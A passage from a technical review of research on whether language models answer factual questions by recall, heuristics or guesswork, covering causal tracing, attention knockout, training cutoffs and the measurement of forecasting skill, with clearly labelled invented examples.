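share restored = (P_restored − P_noisy) / |P_normal − P_noisy|

In a hypothetical example, the probability of "Sicily" is 0.80 in the normal run and 0.10 in the noisy one. If restoring one activation raises it to 0.45, the share recovered is 0.35 / 0.70, or one half. Without this division, answers that had a high probability to begin with would dominate the average.

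The researchers traced 1,000 examples from each group in GPT-2 XL. For exact recall, the importance of activations peaked clearly at the subject's last token, in the feed-forward blocks of the middle layers. Meng and colleagues had found the same peak and concluded that these blocks retrieve what the model has stored about the subject. The other groups did not show this peak. For guesswork and generic text, the activations that mattered most were in the late layers at the last token of the sentence. For heuristic answers, no single position stood out. Both Llama 2 models gave similar results.

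Averaging across groups can hide these differences. When Saynova and colleagues combined recall, heuristic answers and guesswork in roughly equal numbers, the average again peaked at the subject's last token, even though about two thirds of the answers did not come from recall. A peak in the average is therefore weak evidence of how the model produced any one answer.

### Cutting attention to the subject

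Attention knockout tests how much an answer depends on information from one part of the sentence. The researcher prevents the last token from attending to the subject's tokens in a group of neighbouring layers, nine at a time in GPT-2 XL, and measures the change in the answer's probability. Repeating this for different layers shows which ones normally pass the subject's information to the last token. The table compares the approximate results with those from causal tracing.

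| Group | Where restoring activations helps most | Fall in the answer's probability without attention to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Middle feed-forward blocks, subject's last token | 80% |
| Guesswork | Late layers, last token of the sentence | 40% |
| Heuristic answer | No single position | None |
| Generic text | Late layers, last token of the sentence | 7% |

Guesswork still depends considerably on the subject. Even without any facts about Joseph Clay, a model can identify the name as an English personal name, which makes Ohio a better guess than Osaka. Guesses also depended heavily on the rest of the sentence. Cutting attention to the other words lowered the probability of guesses by about 50 per cent, as it did for generic text, and had a smaller effect on exact recall.

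The result for heuristic answers is harder to explain. If the model infers "Ukraine" from the name Serok Nuvrome, cutting attention to the name should make "Ukraine" less likely. Saynova and colleagues examined answers based on names separately from answers based on wording. The cut made name-based answers only slightly less likely and wording-based answers more likely. The increase makes sense because wording-based answers don't need the name. The researchers say they need further analysis to better explain the small decrease. Perhaps information from the name had already reached the later words in layers outside the cut. Attention knockout did not reliably identify name-based inference, even in examples chosen to show it.

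The groups also differ in ways unrelated to how the model finds an answer. The recall group contains correct answers about well-known subjects, the guesswork group contains answers about obscure subjects, and the heuristic group contains answers about subjects that do not exist. The model probably also gives the recalled answers higher probabilities. Saynova and colleagues found that the tracing results within a group changed with the answer's probability, so some of the contrast between groups may reflect the model's confidence or the subject's fame.

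### Identifying single answers

To find out whether tracing can classify individual answers, Saynova and colleagues trained a small neural network on the results for three tokens: the subject's first and last tokens and the last token of the sentence. The network was correct for 72 or 73 per cent of the test examples from GPT-2 XL (the paper gives both figures), 78 per cent of those from Llama 2 7B and 74 per cent of those from Llama 2 13B. Random choice among four groups would be correct 25 per cent of the time. For GPT-2 XL, the predictions were as follows:

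| True group | Predicted recall | Predicted heuristic | Predicted guesswork | Predicted generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 180 | 52 | 15 | 3 |
| Heuristic answer | 28 | 184 | 29 | 9 |
| Guesswork | 15 | 51 | 138 | 46 |
| Generic text | 2 | 11 | 10 | 227 |

Generic text, which is the easiest to recognise by other means, raises the overall score. The network identified only 55 per cent of the guesses. It labelled just 15 of the 250 guesses as recall, but if guesses outnumbered recalled answers nine to one, as they might for recent events, about 43 per cent of the answers it labelled as recall would be guesses.

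Saynova and colleagues also do not report a comparison with a classifier given only the question, like the ones Kazei later used for refusals. Such a classifier might do well here, because invented fantasy names are easy to tell from well-known names.

### Adding up the subject and the relation

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) studied how a model combines what it has stored about a subject with what the question asks for, which causal tracing does not show. They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. They wrote 106 prompts, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", covering ten relations. The correct answer was always among the model's ten most likely next tokens.

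Before a model assigns probabilities, it gives every token a score, called a logit. The score is approximately a sum of contributions from different parts of the model, so researchers can work out how much each part adds to the score of "Italy". Chughtai and colleagues did this for the feed-forward layers and for attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention in each layer. They also split each head's contribution according to the words it drew on, and found four sources of support for the correct answer:

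- Subject heads draw on the subject and promote things connected with it, such as Italy and Rome for the Colosseum. They do this even when the question doesn't call for it, so "basketball" gets a boost when the question is which country Michael Jordan is from.
- Relation heads draw on words such as "is in the country of" and promote many countries, largely regardless of the subject.
- Mixed heads draw on both.
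- Feed-forward layers at the last token also promote many answers that fit the relation.

Leaving aside some components that lowered the correct answer's score, subject heads supplied 18 per cent of it, relation heads 24 per cent, mixed heads 27 per cent and feed-forward layers 30 per cent. "Italy" comes first because it gets support both for its connection with the Colosseum and for being a country, while "Rome" and "Spain" each lack one of these. The runners-up for the country of the Eiffel Tower also fit this account, since the model's most likely tokens after France were Belgium and Paris.

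Removing the direct contribution of any of the four sources made the model's predictions worse. On questions about which country a landmark is in, the loss rose by 250 per cent without the subject heads and by 710 per cent without the relation heads. On questions about athletes' sports, the loss rose by only 17 per cent without the subject heads but by 346 per cent without the mixed heads. Information about the subject must therefore often reach the answer through mixed heads.

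In another test on the sports questions, Chughtai and colleagues swapped the outputs of the five strongest relation heads between prompts about different athletes. On average, this did not make the model less accurate, which suggests that these heads contribute little information about the individual athlete. But they consistently favour some answers over others. BERT-large was similarly biased towards some answers when Cao and colleagues removed the subject from its prompts.

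The additive account suggests how a model without the result of the final can still answer with a national team. This is an inference, because Chughtai and colleagues tested only facts their model had learned. Suppose Portugal won the 2022 Harbour Cup in Lisbon, and a model has only five possible completions for the prompt "The winner of the Harbour Cup final was" with the year added. The scores below are invented. The probability of each completion is the exponential of its total score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all five.

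| Completion | Score from the relation | Score from the subject (2022) | Probability for 2022 | Probability for 2026, no score from the subject | Probability for 2026, half the 2022 subject score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 5.0 | 0 | 1.6% | 45.8% | 14.7% |
| France | 4.6 | 0 | 1.1% | 30.7% | 9.8% |
| Portugal | 4.1 | 5.0 | 95.6% | 18.6% | 72.8% |
| Norway | 2.7 | 0 | 0.2% | 4.6% | 1.5% |
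| Lisbon | 0 | 5.0 | 1.6% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

For 2022, Portugal has the highest total, 9.1, because both the relation and the subject add to its score. For 2026, if the subject adds nothing, the four national teams still share 99.7 per cent of the probability, because the relation's contribution is unchanged. The model then picks Spain, the team it scores highest before taking the particular final into account.

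The last column shows how the model could name the earlier winner instead. If half of the subject's score for 2022 carries over to the new final, the model names Portugal and gives it a probability of 73 per cent. The answer is again in the correct category, but the error now comes from a stored fact about a different event.

Real models don't separate the subject and the relation this neatly. In Pythia-6.9b, some relation heads favoured the correct sport for each athlete while attending only to the relation, apparently because earlier layers had copied information about the athlete to that part of the prompt. When the researchers blocked that transfer, the preference disappeared. They warn that larger models may use more complex mechanisms. They also concede that their boundaries between types of head are somewhat arbitrary, and their prompts mostly have common answers such as sports and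 countries.

### Tests on later models

PRISM and the additive account are based on models from 2019 to 2023 and on prompts that are short sentences naming the subject first. Researchers have since repeated parts of this work on newer models, but these are still small compared with current commercial ones.

The peak at the subject's last token appears in different components in different models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, ran causal tracing on 17 models, using 100 CounterFact sentences with correct completions. In the GPT and Llama models, restoring early feed-forward blocks helped most. In the Qwen models, including one that DeepSeek had trained further, restoring early attention layers had a large effect instead.

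A second test did not confirm this. When Choe and colleagues restored the other activations but left those attention layers in their noisy state, the models lost little of the recovered probability. They argue that this test did not suppress attention enough, and that setting the attention output to zero supports their original result. Either way, a peak in the feed-forward blocks is not a dependable sign of recall across model families. Choe and colleagues also selected sentences for correct answers, as in the studies that Saynova and colleagues criticised, so some of those answers may have come from heuristics.

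*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) examines when an answer emerges, using TunedLens, an existing tool that converts each layer's activations into a provisional prediction. It covers four models, including GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75 per cent of the time, and later layers replaced about 80 per cent of these predictions. The paper calls such early predictions guesses, but they are mostly words like "the", which would fail PRISM's first test.

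*Guess or Recall?* (2025) uses "guess" and "recall" in yet another sense, to classify passages of text that a model has memorised. It links "guess" to lower attention layers and "recall" to higher ones. These results don't contradict PRISM's, because reproducing a passage is a different task from answering a question about a subject.

One of Gupta and colleagues' experiments is relevant to whether models identify a category before an entity. They gave the models four solved examples, then a question with a fixed set of answers, such as the letters A to D or the words "positive" and "negative". The valid answers rose to the top of the ranking in roughly the first half of the layers, and the models chose between them in the second half. The researchers then copied activations from a question about sentiment into a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter if they did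 this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" if they did it in a late one.

In this experiment the models settled on the kind of answer before choosing one, but the prompts supplied the options, whereas a question about the Harbour Cup doesn't list the teams. For ordinary facts, Gupta and colleagues found that correct single-token answers first ranked top at about layer 15 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 of 32 in Llama 3 8B. When the models were right, answers of several tokens took more layers to emerge than single-token ones, but this difference disappeared when the models were wrong. The researchers suggest studying this further as a way to tell correct recall from incorrect recall, though they did not test facts the models had never seen.

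Wrong answers can also depend on the subject of the prompt as strongly as correct ones do. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, gave 12,293 factual prompts to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Whenever a model answered wrongly, they blocked attention to the subject and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error an associated hallucination. For example, a model may say Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often occur together. They called the remaining errors unassociated, as when a model that has no information about Brenda Johnston says she was born in Portland.

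Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues used the attention test to assign these labels, so it can't also be evidence that associated errors resemble recall. They therefore altered the activations at the subject and at the last token, which affected associated errors and correct answers in much the same way but had less effect on unassociated errors.

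This similarity makes associated errors hard to detect. The researchers scored several detectors by how often they rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a correct one, where 0.5 is chance. For Llama 3 8B, the detectors scored 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated errors but only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated ones. Training a model to refuse worked for 82 per cent of unassociated errors and 33 per cent of associated ones. Associated errors made up 14 per cent of answers about the most popular group of subjects and 1 per cent of answers about the least popular.

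A famous tournament is a well-known subject, so a model that names the 2022 winner when asked about 2026 may be making an associated error. Cheang and colleagues did not test events after the cutoff. If the error is of this kind, though, attention knockout could make the wrong answer look like recall, because the model would have retrieved a stored fact, but not the one the user asked for.

Cheang and colleagues used the attention test to divide only the wrong answers, and counted every correct answer as recall. The answer "Sweden" for Astrid Lindgren would therefore count as recall even if the model had inferred it from her name.

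## Comparing answers before and after the cutoff

A model that correctly answers a question about an event after its training cutoff must have inferred the answer from earlier information or guessed it by luck, since the answer wasn't in its training data. Comparing the model's accuracy on events before and after the cutoff should therefore show how much that accuracy depends on the facts being in its training data. The comparison only works if the researcher knows when the cutoff is and chooses events that are otherwise alike.

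### Finding the cutoff

The developer's declared cutoff is the natural starting point, but a model's knowledge may thin out earlier. Cheng and colleagues attributed part of the mismatch to the many old pages in recent web snapshots that developers collect, and to deduplication software that misses some copies. Asking the model for its cutoff is even less reliable. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Grok-4, it gave November 2023, a year before the date its developer, xAI, had declared. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave September 2021, almost three years before its declared cutoff of July 2024.

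Pęzik and colleagues instead infer the cutoff from answers to their news questions, about seven for each week from 2021 to 2025. They instruct every model to answer briefly, not to speculate, and to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, scores each reply 0, 1 or 2 against the reference answer. On 500 of the questions, its scores agreed closely with those of two human raters (Cohen's kappa was 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

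The researchers then put the scores in order of the events' dates and run PELT, an algorithm that finds sudden changes in a series. PELT divides the series into segments and picks the division with the lowest total cost:

total cost = Σ (cost of each segment) + β × (number of changepoints)

The cost of a segment measures how far its scores lie from their average, often as a sum of squared differences. The penalty β keeps the algorithm from adding a changepoint for every small fluctuation. Suppose a model scores 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 on ten questions. As a single segment, the series has an average of 1 and a cost of 8. Splitting it after the fifth question gives averages of 1.8 and 0.2 and lowers the total cost to 1.6. Any further split lowers the cost by less than 0.2, so with β = 1 the algorithm reports only that one changepoint.

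The table shows results for five models, from October 2025.

| Model | Declared cutoff | Changepoints | Average score before the first changepoint (out of 2) | Refusals after the last changepoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 1.67 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 1.25 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 1.11 | 46% |
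| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | 0.72 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | January 2024 | 0.36 | 13% |

Claude Sonnet 4 has what Pęzik and colleagues call partial cutoffs. Its average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. The researchers suggest that its first round of pretraining may have ended in early 2023, and that later training added only a selection of newer text. That is possible, but their results also show a drop one week later for Kimi K2, Gemma 3 27B and two versions of Mistral Medium. Four developers are unlikely to have all finished a phase of training at almost the same time. Perhaps the models share a source of web text that contains less material from then on, or the questions became harder.

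The result also depends on the model's ability. Google declared the same cutoff for both Gemma models, but the smaller one's score dropped four months earlier. Its score was low for every period and had little room to fall, so the date of the drop is less certain.

Refusals also make the comparison harder to interpret, because a chat model may decline to discuss a period that its training data covers. They also affect how many guesses there are to study. Claude Sonnet 4 refused almost every question after its last changepoint. GPT-OSS-120B answered about two thirds of the questions after its own, and its average score across all of them, including refusals, was 0.19 out of 2. If refusals scored zero, the answers it gave averaged about 0.28, so most of them were wrong, even though the instructions offered "I don't know" as a reply.

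A before-and-after comparison is safest when the earlier events come from before a model's first changepoint and the later ones from well after its declared cutoff. The training data may only partly cover events in between.

### Seen and unseen questions for OLMo 2

When a model's training data is public, researchers can check directly what it contains. Ye and colleagues did this for the chat versions of OLMo 2 with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. For the "seen" questions, they took passages from the training text and had another model, Qwen 2.5 32B, write a four-option multiple-choice question about each. For the "unseen" questions, which cover events after the cutoff, they list 220 from RealTime QA, a collection of questions about current news, and 524 based on Wikipedia articles about current events. Each model answered every question 11 times, and its accuracy is the average share of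 correct answers.

Models can answer some questions about recent events from older knowledge. To remove these questions, Ye and colleagues first asked the unseen questions without the options, again 11 times per model. They discarded a question if any of the three models got it right even once. The main results use the filtered questions, and an appendix reports results for the unfiltered ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt contained no solved examples.

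| Questions | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, from web text | 70.09 | 74.33 | 80.22 |
| Seen, about entities that occur only once | 53.64 | 60.92 | 68.23 |
| Unseen, RealTime QA, filtered | 33.88 | 38.18 | 43.64 |
| Unseen, RealTime QA, unfiltered | 24.59 | 31.98 | 41.78 |
| Unseen, current events, filtered | 32.92 | 36.36 | 43.81 |
| Unseen, current events, unfiltered | 47.51 | 52.56 | 60.52 |

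Larger models did better on both seen web questions and filtered RealTime QA questions, but the gap between the two was about 36 points at every size.

However, the filter makes the gap hard to interpret. It keeps only the questions that models failed, so a low score is partly a result of the selection, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. On current events, the filter lowered accuracy by 15 to 17 points. Ye and colleagues state that accuracy on unseen content stays below 50 per cent even at 32B. This is true of the filtered questions, but accuracy on current events is 60.52 per cent without the filter.

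For RealTime QA, the filter had the opposite effect, and the 7B model's unfiltered accuracy was no better than chance. Removing questions that a model could answer should not make the remaining ones easier. The two sets probably differ in some other way, which the appendix does not explain.

The choice of seen questions matters just as much. Entities that occur only once in the training text are a closer match for recent events than famous ones. On questions about these rare entities, the models did only 6 to 8 points better than on unfiltered current events. This comparison is also biased, because the models can answer some unfiltered questions from older knowledge. Even so, much of the larger gap may come from how often the training text mentions the subject. The two groups of questions also differ in origin, since a language model wrote the seen ones from single passages, and Ye and colleagues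 did not match the groups for difficulty.

### What four options can measure

The 32B model picked the right option for about 44 per cent of the filtered questions, although it had never answered them correctly without options. Random choice would be correct 25 per cent of the time. The options must therefore have helped, probably because the model could rule out some as implausible.

The options can also reveal the category of the answer, as they do in *BEAR*. One of the solved examples that Ye and colleagues used asks for a restaurant's head chef and offers four chefs, so a question like this tests only the choice of entity. Adding options of other kinds, such as a restaurant or a city, could test some category knowledge, but the options would still suggest answers that the model might not have produced on its own.

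Solved examples also show a model what kind of answer is expected. Five of them raised the 7B model's accuracy by 6 points on seen web questions, but by only 2 on filtered RealTime QA questions. Ye and colleagues conclude that examples help a model retrieve facts it has stored but can't supply missing ones. But on unfiltered questions about current events, the same examples raised accuracy by 5 points, almost as much as on the seen questions. As with BERT-large, an improvement after solved examples is weak evidence that the model knew the facts.

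Ye and colleagues also measured consistency, the share of a model's 11 answers that went to its most frequent choice. It was between 71 and 80 per cent on filtered unseen questions and between 83 and 95 per cent on seen ones. A model that chose at random would have a consistency of about 41 per cent, because at least one of the four options always comes up more than a quarter of the time. The models therefore tended to repeat the same answer even when the event was not in their training data. On unfiltered RealTime QA questions, consistency was lower, at 56 to 68 per cent, but still well above the random level.

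A stable answer is therefore not proof of recall. Ye and colleagues repeated the same question without rewording it, which is an easier test of stability than PRISM's. A model that tends to answer "B" would also look consistent.

Finally, Ye and colleagues showed the models their own answers and asked whether each was correct. The 32B model judged its answers correctly 80 to 84 per cent of the time for seen questions, but only 53 to 55 per cent for filtered unseen ones. The researchers interpret this as a collapse of the model's ability to assess itself.

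Much of the drop could come from the lower share of correct answers to unseen questions, which weakens that conclusion. About 80 to 83 per cent of the model's answers to seen questions were right, so it could have scored almost as well on them by approving every answer. On filtered unseen questions, approving every answer would score only 44 per cent, and rejecting every answer 56 per cent. On the unfiltered questions, the model judged correctly in 64 to 67 per cent of cases, 4 to 9 points better than always giving the same verdict. Ye and colleagues concede that they did not account for the balance of right and wrong answers.

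### Fame and coverage

Another comparison shows an even larger gap. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied whether models can combine facts they know individually, such as the dates of several historical events. As a check, they wrote 31 questions about events from November 2024 or later and worded each in four ways. The table gives the percentage of answers their automatic judge accepted.

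| Model | Historical facts | Events after the cutoff | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.7 | 33.1 | −54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.9 | 29.0 | −60.9 |
| DeepHermes-3-8B | 88.0 | 17.7 | −70.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 78.8 | 7.3 | −71.5 |

The historical facts include the invention of the telephone and the start of the French Revolution, which books and websites have described many times. The recent facts come from politics, science, sport, culture and product launches. The drop therefore reflects differences in fame and subject as well as the effect of the cutoff. This mattered little for Yu and colleagues, who wanted to know whether their main results depended on memorised facts, but it makes the figures a poor estimate of the effect of the cutoff alone.

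Qwen3-8B got a third of the recent answers right, which is also surprising. Some events may have been predictable. Yu and colleagues also found that the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sometimes accepted an abstention as a correct answer. The model's training data may also extend past November 2024. Yu and colleagues say they verified that every event came after every model's cutoff, but Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) report in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* that the developer of the Qwen models does not publish a cutoff.

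One way to control for fame is to ask models with different cutoffs the same questions. For *TiEBe*, Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) collected events from Wikipedia's yearly summaries for 2015 to 2025, covering 22 countries and the world as a whole. DeepSeek-V3 wrote questions from the news reports cited on those pages and judged nine models' answers. Accuracy was fairly steady for events up to 2022 but lower for events from 2023 to 2025, and most models also refused questions about these later events more often.

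However, the mix of events changes over the years. Questions about Mexico and Indonesia make up 39 per cent of the set for 2018 to 2020 but 8 per cent for 2023 to 2025, counting translated versions. This could affect the results, because models know much more about some countries than others. Even for events before 2023, models scored at least 20 points lower on questions about nine countries than on questions about the United States. The largest gap was 40 points, about the same as the gap between seen and unseen questions for OLMo 2.

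A comparison of two OpenAI models avoids this problem. GPT-4.1, whose cutoff is in mid-2024, scored 14 points higher overall than GPT-4o, whose cutoff is October 2023. On events before 2023, it led by 2 points. If every question counted equally, its lead on events from 2023 onwards would be about 31 points. Both models answered the same questions, so the events' fame and difficulty can't explain the larger lead on recent events. GPT-4.1's newer training data is the likely cause, although the models differ in other ways and part of the recent period is after both cutoffs.

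Another way is to measure fame and adjust for it. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) developed NameRank, a score for how many of 36 models recognise a name. They ask each model what it knows about a person, product or event, giving only a short description. For a news event, the description gives the type of event, place, month and year. A reply counts only if it contains a specific, correct fact that was not in the description or easy to guess. Knowing only the category is therefore not enough, and made-up people and products score close to zero.

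Li and Shi applied this to 258 news events from 2021 to 2023 and recorded how often people viewed each event's Wikipedia page in its first year. On average, 61 per cent of the models recognised an event in the least-viewed tenth (typically about 2,400 views), compared with 95 per cent for an event in the most-viewed tenth (typically about 3.3 million).

Among events with equal numbers of views, those from 2023 scored 0.132 lower than those from 2021, on a scale from 0 to 1. Those from 2022 scored only 0.033 lower, which could be chance. Nearly all of the events took place before the models' cutoffs, so the models' knowledge starts to decline before the cutoff. One likely reason is that people keep writing about an event for years, and a model whose data ends soon after the event misses the later text. A test that compares the last months before a cutoff with the first months after it would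 therefore underestimate the effect of the cutoff.

Li and Shi also compared models whose cutoffs fell before and after certain groups of authors published their work. In two matched comparisons, recognition of these authors rose by 0.24 and 0.17 less than recognition of a control group. Li and Shi conclude that most models did not know these authors because the authors were obscure, whatever the cutoff. So a model may fail a question about a recent event that it would not have learned about even with a later cutoff. Newer models also recognised more names in general, so an improvement from one model to the next may not come from newer training data.

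In another test, Li and Shi asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro which of two names they knew more about. The models tended to choose the name that was more widely recognised across the group of 36, and their choices had almost no relation to how well they had described each name. A single reply per name is a noisy measure of a model's knowledge, and the test did not cover different editions of the same event. But if the pattern holds, a model might rate its knowledge of the 2026 Harbour Cup highly simply because the tournament is famous.

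### Adding the missing text

The closest comparison tests the same model on the same questions before and after further training on newer text. Öncel and colleagues did this with six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, continuing each model's pretraining on web pages that a crawler had collected after the model's cutoff. Only 30 to 40 per cent of the page addresses were new, and the crawler had visited the rest before.

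The researchers tested the models on Daily Oracle, a collection of true-or-false and multiple-choice questions from daily news. They recorded whether each answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. On multiple-choice questions about events after the cutoff, 11.8 per cent of OLMo 2 7B's answers became right and 6.0 per cent became wrong, a net gain of 5.8 points. The table gives the net change in accuracy for all six models, in percentage points.

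| Model | Multiple choice, before the cutoff | Multiple choice, after | True or false, before | True or false, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | +2.0 | +5.8 | +16.7 | +12.2 |
| OLMo 2 1B | +3.4 | +3.2 | +7.7 | +4.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −1.0 | +4.7 | +7.7 | +5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.1 | +3.1 | −0.3 | +1.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −2.6 | +6.4 | +3.0 | +4.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +0.2 | +1.2 | −2.5 | −1.1 |

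If the new text mainly supplied missing facts, scores should rise more on questions about later events than on questions about earlier ones. Multiple-choice scores did, rising by an average of 4.1 points for later events and 0.5 for earlier ones. True-or-false scores rose by an average of 4.6 points for later events and 5.4 for earlier ones. Öncel and colleagues attribute the gains on earlier events mainly to old pages in the new data. The models may also have become better at true-or-false questions regardless of topic.

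Another test used questions from pages published after the last of the new training text, so no model could have been trained on the reports behind them. Five of the six models still improved. The average gain was 0.028 in macro-F1, a score that gives each possible answer, such as "true" or "false", equal weight, compared with 0.043 on the main set of questions about events after the cutoff. Some of this may be noise, since retraining two of the models changed their scores by 0.012 and 0.015.

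Öncel and colleagues take this result as evidence that the models had not merely memorised pages. It also means that a gain after training on newer text does not prove that a model is recalling the answers. A model can learn from newer text who holds an office or which companies are in dispute, which makes later events easier to guess. In another test, the researchers wrote questions from articles in the new training text. The models improved about as much on these as on Daily Oracle, where only about 1 per cent of the questions came from such articles. We would expect a larger gain on the questions from the training articles if the models were mostly recalling facts from them.

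### A matched experiment

The studies differ in how well they separate the effect of the cutoff from other causes.

| Study | What differs in the comparison | Difficulty | Fame and coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pęzik and colleagues | Date of the event | Same procedure for writing questions, no matching | Widely reported stories only, no matching |
| Ye and colleagues | Seen or unseen, and the source of the question | Not controlled | Counted for seen entities, not matched with unseen ones |
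| Yu and colleagues | Historical or recent fact | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| Almeida and colleagues, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Model | Same questions | Same events |
| Li and Shi, news events | Year of the event | Same form of question | Adjusted for page views |
| Öncel and colleagues | Newer training text | Same questions | Same events |

All of them score the answer as a whole. They can show that models know less about later events, but not whether the models still name the right kind of thing. An experiment that measures both would combine the best features of these designs:

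1. Choose about 200 recurring events, such as tournaments, prizes and elections, before looking at any model's answers.
2. For each, pick one edition from before the model's first changepoint and one from well after its declared cutoff, with similar numbers of page views.
3. Ask for the winner of both editions in the same words, changing only the year, and let the model answer freely.
4. Decide from the wording which category is correct, then score the category and the entity separately. Count refusals on their own.
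5. Put the same questions to a later version of the model whose training data covers both editions.

Questions about recurring events keep almost the same subject and wording each time. The events also don't seem unusually hard for models to tell apart. Of Li and Shi's 258 news events, 106 belonged to a series, and models recognised these about as often as one-off events with the same number of page views.

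The later model's scores show whether the newer editions are harder for reasons unrelated to the cutoff. The effect of the cutoff is the change in the older model's score minus the change in the later model's score. The following percentages are invented. The entity score covers only answers in the right category.

| | Category, earlier editions | Category, later editions | Entity, earlier editions | Entity, later editions |
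|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 97 | 95 | 80 | 22 |
| Later model | 98 | 97 | 84 | 77 |

The older model's category score falls by 2 points and the later model's by 1, which leaves 1 point attributable to the cutoff. Their entity scores fall by 58 and 7 points, which leaves 51 points attributable to the cutoff. This result would support the claim that models still know the category when they don't know the particular fact. If the later model's entity score on the later editions were also 22, the older model's low score would more likely be due to obscure editions or difficult questions.

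Two hundred events would be enough to detect a modest loss of category knowledge. If the older model got the category right for one edition but not the other in 5 per cent of the series, the margin of error for the difference between its two category scores would be about 3 points.

The entity score needs a baseline too, because a figure of 22 per cent is hard to interpret alone. The tester should report how often guessing the most frequent past winner would have been right, and how often the model named the previous winner. Forecasting skill can also raise the score, so the later editions should exclude any whose winner was almost certain in advance. Including obscure editions from before the cutoff, like the obscure questions in ConfabQA, would help to separate the effect of a missing fact from that of a recent date. With an open model, the tester could also compare the winners' within-category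 ranks.

A later commercial model usually differs from its predecessor in more than its training data, so continuing to pretrain an open model such as OLMo 2 gives a more closely matched pair. The tester could remove from the new text every report on a random half of the later editions. General improvements, such as practice with the format or newer background knowledge, would help equally on both halves. Any extra gain in the entity score for the half whose reports were kept would therefore come from text about those events.

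## Correct answers without recall and wrong answers despite storage

In the invented figures for the matched experiment, the older model named the right winner for 22 per cent of the later editions. It couldn't have recalled those answers, because its training text contained none of the results. Similarly, a wrong answer about an earlier edition doesn't prove that the result was missing from the training text, because a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it.

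### Ways to be right about an unseen event

The model in the opening example, whose training data ends in April 2026, could answer questions about the Harbour Cup correctly in several ways:

- Asked who heads the tournament's governing body, it names the person elected in 2024, who is still in office.
- Asked where the 2026 final took place, it names the city that the organisers chose in 2023.
- Asked who won, it names Norway because Norway had the best results in qualifying.
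- Asked who won, it draws Norway at random from its spread of probabilities, in which Norway has 3 per cent.

The answers about the office-holder and the host city combine recall of older facts with an assumption that nothing has changed since. That assumption can be wrong. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) point out in *Memory vs. Context?* that Argentina were football's world champions from 2022 until they lost the 2026 final to Spain, so a model trained before that final has stored an outdated fact. A model trained in 2018 would also have placed the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, but they were postponed to 2021.

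Naming Norway because of its qualifying results is a forecast. It differs from recall because no training text stated the answer, and from guesswork because stored facts about this case support it. It also differs from relying on category knowledge, such as how often each country has won the World Cup. A model that knew only that would have named Brazil, which has won most often, as the 2026 winner. A model that also considered recent results might have correctly named Spain, the European champions. But several other teams also had good recent results, so one correct answer is weak evidence of skill.

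Evidence about a particular case changes a probability by a factor that depends on how strongly the evidence favours one outcome:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (frequency of the evidence among winners / frequency among other teams)

If Norway's base rate is 3 per cent, its odds of winning are 3 to 97. If an unbeaten record in qualifying is four times as common among eventual winners as among other teams, Norway's unbeaten record raises those odds to 12 to 97, or 11 per cent. The model has learned something useful about this tournament, but it would probably still answer "Spain". A test that scores only the most likely answer would not detect the improvement.

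### Base rates and calibration

To detect forecasting skill, a tester needs the model's probabilities for many events and a base rate to compare them with. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

An invented test has 100 questions about whether a defending champion will win again, and the champion wins in 30 cases. In 50 of the cases the champion has kept its best players, and it wins in 25 of these. In the other 50 it has lost those players, and it wins in 5.

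| Forecaster | Forecast, best players kept | Forecast, best players lost | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the base rate | 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| Uses the evidence, calibrated | 50% | 10% | 0.17 |
| Uses the evidence, overconfident | 90% | 10% | 0.25 |

The forecaster that always gives the base rate is calibrated, since 30 per cent of the events it rates at 30 per cent happen. Calibration alone therefore doesn't show knowledge of the particular case. The calibrated forecaster that uses the evidence scores better because it also separates likely winners from unlikely ones. The overconfident forecaster separates them too, but it scores worse than the base rate because it gives a 90 per cent chance to champions that win only half the time. So a model that is overconfident in useful evidence can do worse than if it had ignored that evidence.

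A test like this needs many questions. With 50 events in a group, the margin of error for the share that happen is about 14 percentage points, so the tester could not tell a true frequency of 50 per cent from one of 60 per cent. The events also have to come after the model's cutoff, and the model must not be able to search for the results. Öncel and colleagues ran experiments close to this design, but they scored the models' answers rather than their probabilities.

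### Why forecasts of the past don't count

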